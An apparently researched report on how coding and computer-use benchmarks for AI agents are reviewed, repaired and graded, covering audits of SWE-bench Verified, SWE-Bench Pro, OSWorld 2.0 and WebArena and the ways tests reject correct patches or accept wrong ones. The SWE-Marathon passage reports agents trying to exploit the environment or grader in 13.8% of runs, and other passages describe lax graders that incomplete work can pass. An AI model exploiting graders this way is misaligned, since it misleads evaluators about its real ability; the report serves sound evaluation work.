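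Even so, the filter seems to have removed many tasks that were unfair to agents. GPT-4o's score with the best harness rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the verified one. To check whether the score rose only because easier tasks passed the filter, OpenAI compared tasks with the same estimated working time, and scores were higher within these groups too. The figures also imply that some of the discarded tasks were possible, since GPT-4o could solve roughly 8% of them if all the tasks that passed were about as easy for it as the final 500.

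But the comparison by working time depends on rough estimates. Brand and Denain mention a small check in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four issues that reviewers had estimated at under 15 minutes each. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The engineers may not have known the code as well as reviewers assumed an engineer would, but the gap shows that an estimate can be far below the time a task takes.

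The SWE-bench website describes the tasks as solvable with the available information. This was the opinion of reviewers who had already seen the fix, because their instructions were to open the pull request containing it before they rated the description. A vague bug report can look clear to someone who already knows what the bug was.

Reviewers had to say whether correct patches might fail the tests (false negatives), but they were not asked directly whether wrong patches might pass (false positives). A reviewer who noticed the second risk could report it as another major problem. The review therefore protected much better against false negatives than against false positives.

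Filtering also changed what the benchmark measures. Reviewers removed issues that an engineer could have resolved after asking a question or two. Brand and Denain point out that the remaining issues are a biased sample of programming work, in which reports are clear and most fixes are small.

### Repair: SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) put more of the human effort into rewriting tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro*. Their team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, searched project histories for consecutive versions of the code where the newer one resolved an issue. The changes to the test files became the tests, and the remaining changes became the gold patch. The team excluded very small edits and took at most 100 tasks from any one project. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in about four files.

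The 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and fall into three splits, two of which are private to guard against leaks:

| Split | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | Private, but with published scores |

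A project's history often contains very little about why a change was made or what it should do. One programmer recorded a change as "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no description. The benchmark's writers turned this into a full bug report that describes how the application rejects contact files in a newer format, lists steps to reproduce the failure, and specifies how the importer should handle familiar and unknown fields.

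They also added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, a list of the functions and classes that the tests call. One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The agent has to add Google Books as a fallback source of book details. The requirements include logging a warning and skipping the book if Google returns more than one match. The function list names "fetch_google_book" and gives its file, input and output. Without this list, an agent could write a working function under another name and fail the tests.

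When a task's description didn't match its tests, the writers mostly changed the description rather than the tests. Reviewers dropped any new test that was irrelevant to the task or too broad, and dropped the whole task if no new tests remained. Engineers built a container for each codebase, and the team ran the tests on the reference solution several times to remove tasks with inconsistent results.

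The additions raise scores substantially. With the problem statement, requirements and function list, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%. With the problem statement alone, they resolved 8.4% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false negatives, because agents with less guidance write more varied solutions and the tests accept few of them.

That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the additions also make some design decisions for the agent. The Open Library requirements list the files to edit and specify exactly when the program should fall back on Google Books. Without them, an agent has to make these decisions itself and may make them badly. The experiment can't distinguish wrong designs from correct ones that the tests rejected. Somebody would have to read the failed patches to find out.

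The repaired tasks measure something narrower than the original work. Deng and colleagues say the tasks test whether a model can implement a change from detailed instructions, rather than whether it can resolve ambiguity. The procedure also doesn't have an engineer solve a task from the finished description. That would take a lot of time, since Deng and colleagues estimate that a task may take a professional hours or days.

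### Solving and trial runs: OSWorld 2.0

The XLANG Lab wrote its tasks specially for OSWorld 2.0, so it could change any part of them. Trained annotators wrote most of the tasks and built the documents, environment and grader for each. A second annotator checked every draft for feasibility, ambiguous scoring and overlap with other tasks.

Questionnaires and machine-written proposals yielded few usable tasks, partly because of missing details and implausible documents. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, people who filled in questionnaires also found it hard to judge how complex a task should be. The language model's designs didn't account for other valid ways to do the task, so agents could earn credit without doing the work. XLANG used these proposals only as a source of ideas.

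Each finished task then went through three checks:

1. A coding agent wrote unit tests for the scoring rules and tried the expected ways of solving the task on them.
2. Two people independently completed the task from start to finish. They checked that the instruction and environment contained everything necessary, that the scoring rules matched the request, and that the checkpoints gave sensible weight to each part of the job.
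3. Several leading agents attempted the task, and XLANG read their trajectories for solutions that the task's writer had not expected.

When any of these checks produced a disagreement, the team revised the task or its scoring. It removed tasks that remained ambiguous or impossible.

The trial runs exposed cases where graders accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could receive credit for a driving route. A rigid grader may also reject a correct document over a harmless formatting difference. If XLANG could list the acceptable results, it fixed such false negatives by making the grader more tolerant. Otherwise, it tightened the instruction or dropped the task.

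Having people complete the tasks gives much better evidence that the tasks are possible than asking whether they look possible. A missing password or unreadable attachment stops anyone who tries to do the work, but a reviewer filling out a form can easily overlook it. Completing the tasks is also slow. The median task takes about 1.6 hours, so two people need more than three hours combined to complete a typical one, before they discuss or repair anything.

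### What review can miss

A person who completes the task and passes the grader proves that the task is possible. The grader might still reject correct solutions (false negatives) or accept incorrect ones (false positives). Reviewers can't rule this out because they can think of only a few of the solutions that might be submitted. They are especially likely to think of ones like the gold patch when they can see it.

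Agents later submit solutions that reviewers did not imagine. Weak agents fail both broken and difficult tasks, so the two are hard to tell apart. Once agents solve most of the set, the tasks they still fail stand out. In early 2026, OpenAI used these failures to choose tasks for review. It selected 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole verified set. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, after inspecting 40 that none of five leading agents could solve.

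However, some of these faults were visible from the start. One task is to change Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch fails unless it happens to use that name. OpenAI had warned the original reviewers about this kind of mismatch, but all three let the task through. A stronger model's repeated failures led people to look again, but a more careful reader could have found the fault in 2024.

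Reviewing only failures misses tasks with lax graders, because those tasks produce passes and nobody investigates a pass that looks normal. To find false positives, reviewers have to try to cheat the grader or read successful trajectories. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long programming tasks, includes adversarial review of its tests and environments, but agents still tried to exploit the environment or grader in 13.8% of runs. That figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how often the defences failed, but it suggests that a reviewer who assumes agents work honestly will miss a common kind of behaviour.

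### Agents as reviewers

In response to these limits, OpenAI says that agents now make faults much easier to find. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code to check whether an engineer could have worked out a missing detail. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks.

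The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set, while the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The largest difference was in tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher.

These results support using agents to choose which tasks people should review, but they are weaker evidence that agents can replace human reviewers. The engineers first formed their own opinions but could then consult the automatic analysis, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken assumes those tasks are all sound, so the true share could be higher.

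The strongest argument for using agents is that human review takes so much time. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the reviews for SWE-bench Verified took 2,265 hours, which is about 27 minutes per review and four and a half hours for each task that OpenAI kept. They also ran a similar review, in which seven software engineering researchers rated 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with two people per task. This took 882 hours over seven weeks. The raters' agreement never reached the 0.67 threshold, and all seven reported burnout. They often needed up to two hours to get used to a new project, and even then struggled to judge tests for code they did not know well.

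They then built a system in which a language model rates each task three times and the majority decides. It costs $5.10 per 1,000 tasks, compared with about $100,000 for human reviewers. The system flagged 67% of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered unsolvable, so on its own it would have let many suspect tasks through. Some of the tasks it missed may have been sound ones that one reviewer had disliked, and current models would probably do better than those of 2025.

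Agents are probably most useful when they attempt the tasks as well as read them, as in XLANG's trial runs. But these runs reveal only the solutions that agents can find at the time. If XLANG adjusts a grader to accept the unexpected solutions of mid-2026 models, a later model with a different approach may still fail unfairly or find a new loophole. Each release of *OSWORLD 2.0* has fixed versions of its tasks, websites, code and system images. Any correction after publication creates a new release, and scores are comparable only within a release.

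## Grading code changes with tests

SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro all take their tests from the code change that resolved the original issue. A programmer wrote those tests to check one patch, but the benchmarks use them to grade every patch an agent submits. As a result, some correct patches fail and some wrong ones pass. Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong range from about 1% to 20%, depending largely on how thoroughly the researchers checked.

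### Why a project's own tests make an imperfect grader

In an open-source project, a unit test is one safeguard among several. A maintainer also reads the patch before merging it, so the programmer can test a few inputs and leave the rest to the maintainer's judgement. The programmer has just written the patch's new functions, so the tests can call them by name.

A benchmark has no maintainer to review patches, so the tests alone determine whether a patch is accepted. With a perfect grader, a patch would pass if and only if it correctly resolved the issue. A correct patch that fails is a false negative, and an incorrect patch that passes is a false positive. When a benchmark's makers run the tests before and after applying the human fix, or gold patch, they establish only that the old code fails and the gold patch passes, not whether the tests grade any other patch correctly.

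Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and a user reports the crash. One programmer might fix it by returning zero, and another by returning a blank value. A test that requires zero would reject the second fix, though the user never said which they wanted. A test that checks only that the function doesn't crash would accept both fixes, but it would also accept one that returned an arbitrary number, such as 7.

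### Four faults and their effect on the score

OpenAI's audits of the two screened benchmarks describe four main ways in which a task's tests and description can go wrong:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | The tests insist on a detail of the gold patch that the task never mentions, such as a function's name | Lowers it, because correct patches fail |
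| Unstated requirements | The tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out and an engineer could not reasonably infer | Lowers it, because patches that do what the description asks fail |
| Tests that check too little | The tests miss part of the requested behaviour | Raises it, because incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Usually lowers it, because agents that follow the description fail |

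A strict test rejects a patch that does everything the user wanted, but in a different way from the one the test expects. A test with an unstated requirement rejects a patch for lacking something the task description didn't ask for. The two are easy to confuse in practice, and OpenAI has changed its own labels. In February 2026 it treated unstated requirements as a fault in the tests, which it called "wide". By July it treated them as a fault in the description, which it called an "underspecified prompt".

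A task can fairly omit details that an agent can learn by reading the surrounding code, as an engineer who joins a project learns many of its conventions. The task is unfair only if a missing detail is nowhere in the material that the agent can see.

### Two tasks with unfair tests

The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 shows how much one name can distort grading. Pylint includes a tool called Pyreverse, which draws class diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that Pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The user gave a three-line example and asked for the diagram to show the variable's type.

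The human fix included a new helper function, "get_annotation". The project's updated test file begins by importing that function, along with two others, from one of Pyreverse's files. Suppose an agent reads the type hints correctly and draws the right diagram, but names its helper "read_type_hint". When the grader opens the test file, Python can't find "get_annotation" and stops with an import error. None of the tests below that line run, including any that have nothing to do with the helper, so the grader never checks the diagram and the agent scores zero.

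The task sympy-18199 has unstated requirements instead. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function "nthroot_mod" takes three numbers, *a*, *n* and *p*. It looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that the function missed the answer x = 0 whenever a was a multiple of p. Their example used a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. Since 17 × 17 leaves no remainder, zero is a correct answer, but the function did not return it.

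The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues. According to its summary, the function now supports composite moduli, so p can be a product of smaller numbers, such as 15. This takes much more work than adding a missing zero. For example, x² ≡ 4 (mod 15) has four solutions (2, 7, 8 and 13), and a method designed for prime numbers needs extra steps to find them. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent receives only the report about zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

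A benchmark maker could repair each task in two ways. For SymPy, the maker could add the other two issues to the description or remove their tests. For Pylint, the maker could tell the agent what to call the function, as Scale AI's writers did for such names in SWE-Bench Pro, or write a new test that runs Pyreverse on a small program and inspects the diagram. Writing a new test takes more work, but it leaves the agent free to design its own solution.

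### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Both tasks come from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Converted from percentages into tasks, the results were:

- 49 tasks (35.5%) had tests that were too strict.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had tests for unstated requirements.
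- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 59.4% of the 138. As a share of the whole benchmark, it is 82 ÷ 500 = 16.4%.

Nobody audited the other 362 tasks, so 16.4% is a minimum if OpenAI's judgements are right. The true share of tasks with overly strict tests may not be much higher, because o3 consistently solved the remaining tasks, which would be unlikely if their tests rejected most correct patches. But the audit would have missed most tests that check too little, because these make a task easier to pass.

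Brand and Denain had based their lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid, on the 85 tasks that no leading agent had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, the invalid tasks among all 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved as well raised the estimate to 10%.

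The two estimates differ partly because the reviewers examined different sets of tasks. An agent may occasionally guess a name that the task doesn't state, so a faulty task can be missing from a list of tasks that no model solved and still appear on a list of tasks that one model solved unreliably. The reviewers also seem to have judged differently. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the 40 tasks they inspected. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%. Even the top of that range is below OpenAI's 59.4%, although Brand and Denain say they judged strictly to get an upper bound. OpenAI had more people look at each task, which gave it more chances to notice a fault.

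If agents failed all 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best agent had already reached 80.9%. Scores could still exceed that limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by what it had seen in training. A further gain of a few points would be weak evidence of programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's estimate, now marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" on its results page.

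### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit, a researcher working with investigator agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a group of engineers judged 249 broken.

The two reviews agreed less about what was wrong. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. Some disagreement is natural, since one person may blame a test for demanding a function name and another may blame the description for omitting it. The engineers also often gave a task several labels. "Not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks the automatic filter had flagged.

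Agents can pass broken tasks, so a reader can't correct the score by assuming that they fail all of them. In the eight months before the audit, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and a score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Some of these probably had tests that checked too little. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated detail or remembered the published fix.

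A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned developers against the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it. Its author used Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature.

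Another of the post's examples comes from Flipt, a tool for turning software features on and off. The project once had a bug in which "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of", and its tests contained the same mistake. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and it passes only if the code answers no, although the correct answer is yes. An agent that follows the requirements fails, while one that reproduces the project's bug passes, so this task can produce both kinds of error.

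OpenAI found fewer lenient tests than the LessWrong audit did. Even the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the public tasks. OpenAI's filter may explain part of the difference, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts nearly anything produces few failures. The LessWrong sample was random, but its author relied on one model's assessment of each task.

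OpenAI's February audit examined the Verified set, which OpenAI had itself created. SWE-Bench Pro belongs to Scale AI, whose project page, *SWE-bench_Pro-os*, records the removal of outdated or unintended tests in February 2026, before the July audit. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole public set and considered 15% to 24% of it unsolvable. The commenter reported raising the problem with the project and getting no reply.

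OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. However, in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its findings without identifying the tasks it had labelled as broken, so other developers can't check those judgements or calculate a score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

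### Wrong patches that pass

To find wrong patches that pass the tests, researchers have to examine patches the benchmark has already accepted. In an early attempt, Aleithan and colleagues manually reviewed 251 patches from an agent built on GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

One cause is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so an agent can break something elsewhere without penalty. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran every available test file on 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. After they excluded unstable tests and rules about code formatting, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older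 format, and Django's own decoder could no longer read the result. The three agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

The grader can also record test results incorrectly. It identifies which tests passed by searching a text log, and *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that its search rules often failed when a test's entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, the grader recorded "Regression for #9362", a comment printed beneath the test's name, as the name itself. If the grader records a test incorrectly, it may fail to detect that an agent's patch breaks that test. The researchers corrected the records for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Most of these corrections changed no verdict, but they exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed.

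Even when every existing test runs properly, some inputs remain untested. A task from the charting library Seaborn requires a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. The project's test uses data with gaps in both the x and y values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that deletes the gaps from each list separately and stops with an error if the lists then differ in length. The patch passes the test but fails if only the x values have a gap.

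UTBoost finds such cases by having GPT-4o write more tests and running them on both the gold patch and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found 26 Verified tasks with weak tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. Correcting these results and the log errors removed 169 passes and changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led by 55.0% to 54.2%, but after the correction it shared first place at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, the researchers removed 176 passes, and 18 of 44 places changed.

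### When a different patch is a wrong patch

Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behaviour that existing tests miss. A language model reads the gold patch and the agent's patch, then writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other. The tool runs each test 20 times on both patches to screen out results that vary by chance. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 passing patches.

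A difference doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct. One incorrect patch concerned a SymPy check that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The gold patch corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

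For the other 51 patches, about two thirds of the sample, they could not decide. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashes when a user saves a figure in a certain way. The agent's patch prevents the crash but leaves the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object Matplotlib draws on. The gold patch keeps the canvas available. The issue doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure needs a canvas.

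Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are incorrect, counting only the certain cases, which inflates the three agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If every undecided patch were also incorrect, the share would be about 31%. The true share is very unlikely to be that high, since many of the differences may not matter to anyone. But when the description is vague, somebody has to decide what the user wanted before better tests can settle which patches are correct.

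### Attacking the tests

Yu later worked with a different team on a more aggressive search. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests for each issue. A program then traces which lines of code affect, or depend on, the lines in the gold patch, and GPT-5 writes further tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
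2. GPT-5 writes deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch that still pass the original tests. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each version is really wrong. If a wrong version passes the stronger tests, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. If a version that works correctly fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. Scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average, and all 30 agents changed places. The original top five fared as follows:

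| Agent | Original score | With UTBoost's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests | Change in rank with SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
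| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

The changes in rank are weaker evidence than the fall in scores. The top five agents began within 2.4 points of one another, and chance alone can move an agent's score by that much between runs. Across all 30 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order.

However, stronger tests can also be unfair. Brand and Denain had warned that adding tests might leave a task that only the gold patch can pass. This happened in SWE-ABS despite the loosening step. The researchers inspected all 500 sets of new tests and found that 53 required details of the gold patch. They corrected these by hand before calculating the main results. When they excluded the 53 tasks, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total.

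Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches did not, and they passed because the original test used a password that was already text. The new test uses other kinds of values, such as whole numbers, and rejects all 25. A careful programmer might well add the conversion, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so an agent's developer could reasonably call the conversion an unstated requirement.

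Two of the researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. This suggests that most of the rejections were deserved, although the people judging the patches were on the team that made the tests.

The same method lowered scores by 16.5 points on average in a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the average drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller. Even so, the result shows that a benchmark can be hard for agents and still have weak tests.

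### How the errors combine

False negatives and false positives partly cancel out, and a simple formula shows how. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, *n* the share of correct patches that the tests reject and *f* the share of incorrect patches that they accept. The agent's expected score is then

score = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f

One set of figures for n and f comes from Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. The company took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the incorrect ones.

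With those rates, an agent that really completes 60% of the tasks would score 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.085 = 49%. An agent that completes only 10% would score about 15%. The tests therefore give scores that are too high for agents that complete less than about 26% of the tasks, and too low for agents that complete more. They also shrink a real gap of ten points between two agents to slightly less than seven.

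These rates can't hold for every agent. They imply that a perfect agent would score 76%, but one model has scored 80.3% on the public tasks. Newer models may be better at guessing what the hidden tests require, or may have seen more of the solutions. Thirty tasks is also a small sample, and the judge will have made mistakes. But if the error rates vary between agents, no single correction will work for all published scores.

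### Tests written for grading

After withdrawing its support for SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. One example is DeepSWE, which has 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check observable behaviour and do not require a particular implementation. For the Pylint task, such a grader would check the diagram but not the function names. Datacurve, which made the benchmark, found that the graders rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of incorrect ones. These are excellent figures, but they come from the benchmark's maker. Writing every grader also takes far more labour than collecting tests from old pull requests.

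Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an agent write some of the tests after seeing the submitted solution. Experts supply recipes for what to check, and the agent adapts them to the submitted code, so a test can call a function by whatever name the solution uses. This allows much shorter instructions. Snorkel AI contrasts its instructions with those for the Google Books task in SWE-Bench Pro, which are about 6,000 characters long and name about 39 pieces of code. But two agents being evaluated may face different tests on the same task, so a difference in their scores could come from the agent that wrote the tests.

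*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures the quality of the tests themselves. For each issue, it collects many patches and sorts them into correct and incorrect ones. Good tests should accept all the correct patches and reject all the others, which is a much stronger requirement than accepting the gold patch and rejecting the old code. The study began with 1,144 tasks, including all 731 public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and used a language model to screen out those whose original tests were weak or tied to one implementation. Sorting the patches still requires an issue description clear enough to determine which ones are correct, and Wang and colleagues often could not determine this from the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

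## Grading browser and desktop tasks

A code repository comes with tests its programmers wrote, but an online shop or a spreadsheet doesn't, so whoever designs a browser or desktop task has to decide what evidence would show that the agent did the job. A grader could check the agent's reply, the page it ended on, the records it changed, the requests its browser sent or screenshots of the whole run. Each leaves something out, so every kind of grader can fail correct runs and pass incorrect ones.

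### Six kinds of grader

If a task asks a question, the grader can compare the agent's reply with a stored answer. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), WebArena does this in three ways, checking that the reply matches the stored text exactly, that it contains certain words, or that a language model judges it to have the same meaning. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The grader accepts only the park's name, so it rejects a reply that the closest park to Portland "is Acadia National Park", according to *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). A looser rule can accept wrong answers. If the correct number of orders is 5 and the grader looks for "5" anywhere in the reply, it will also accept 15.

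For tasks that should end on a particular page, the grader can check the browser's final address. If a shop adds the customer's search terms to the address of each product page, a grader that requires an exact address would reject an agent that found the right product by searching. An address check can also pass an agent that misunderstood the task. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to a repaired edition of WebArena, describes a run that the original grader passed even though the agent only opened the page containing the data it should have retrieved.

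A *state check* examines what the agent left behind, such as a database record, a file or a system setting. If a user asks for a PDF copy of a report without saying where to save it, a script that looks only on the desktop will reject a copy in the documents folder. State checks can also miss unwanted changes, because they usually examine only what should have changed. If an agent buys the right laptop but adds a warranty nobody asked for, a script that looks only for the laptop order will pass it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, treat such a purchase as a failure.

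The grader can also search a log of the requests that the browser sent to the website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes a program to operate a website instead of clicking through its pages. The agent can create the forum post a user wants without sending the form submission that the grader expects, so the grader would reject correct work. A log check that looked only for the submission would also accept an agent that published the post and then deleted it.

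Some graders divide a task into checkpoints and award points for each. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add checkpoints for requirements the user never stated, so an agent can do everything the user asked and still lose points. Checkpoint scores can also be too high for unfinished tasks. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login page can receive full marks for its conduct.

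A *model judge* is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. One task in VisualWebArena, a benchmark that adds images to WebArena's format, was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought them. Judges also reject correct runs, often because they rely on the last screenshot and miss that the agent completed the task earlier.

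### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* (2025) kept the original websites but audited all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and repairing graders that didn't match their tasks. It also replaced text matching with comparisons that depend on the type of data. For tasks that change a site, its grader checks the stored state.

One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent must reply in a fixed format, with separate fields for the kind of work it did, whether it succeeded and the data it found. In ServiceNow's sample run, the agent wrote "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The grader converts these to full month names in lowercase before comparing them with the stored answer, so the mixed abbreviations don't affect the grade. An agent that only opened the right page would fail for reporting the wrong kind of work. The grader uses no language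 model, so it always grades the same run the same way, and a tester can regrade old runs from their logs.

According to its abstract, *WebArena Verified* "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%" for one baseline agent. The abstract gives no base for the percentage, so it could refer to the number of false negatives or to their rate. Suppose the agent really completed 200 of the 812 tasks and the old grader rejected 50 of these correct runs. If the number of false negatives fell by 11%, the new grader would reject about 44 correct runs, and the score would rise by 0.7 percentage points. If the rate fell by 11 percentage points, from 25% to 14%, the new grader would reject 28, and the score would rise by 2.7 points. The wording fits the smaller effect better. In either case, the figure doesn't mean that 11% of the tasks were faulty or that scores rise by 11 points. It also describes only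 one agent and doesn't count any wrong runs that the stricter checks now catch.

Some problems remained after the audit. Chow and colleagues examined 623 of the revised single-site tasks and judged 42 (6.7%) too vague or impossible to complete reliably. They also excluded tasks that leave little for a grader to inspect, such as drafting a message without submitting it.

Studies also grade WebArena differently. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a system that can combine checks of the URL and page with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. *Web$hell* (2026) used the WebArena Verified grader on the 789 tasks its researchers could run. Chow and colleagues credited an agent if it satisfied any grader suited to its way of working, which gives it more chances to pass. A score labelled "WebArena" is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher names the grader.

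### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of 150 recorded failures were wrong verdicts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False negatives made up 10.7 percentage points and broken tasks 4.7. Two language models from different companies reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed.

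| Benchmark | What its grader checks | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of files and applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Answers, addresses, page state and images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
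| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

All five of WebArena's errors came from text matching. Most of OSWorld's false negatives occurred because its scripts did not accept valid alternative solutions. The OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, which XLANG released after fixing more than 300 issues, some of them in the graders, so strict checks remained even after those fixes. AssistantBench's broken tasks depended on live websites that had stopped working or blocked the agent.

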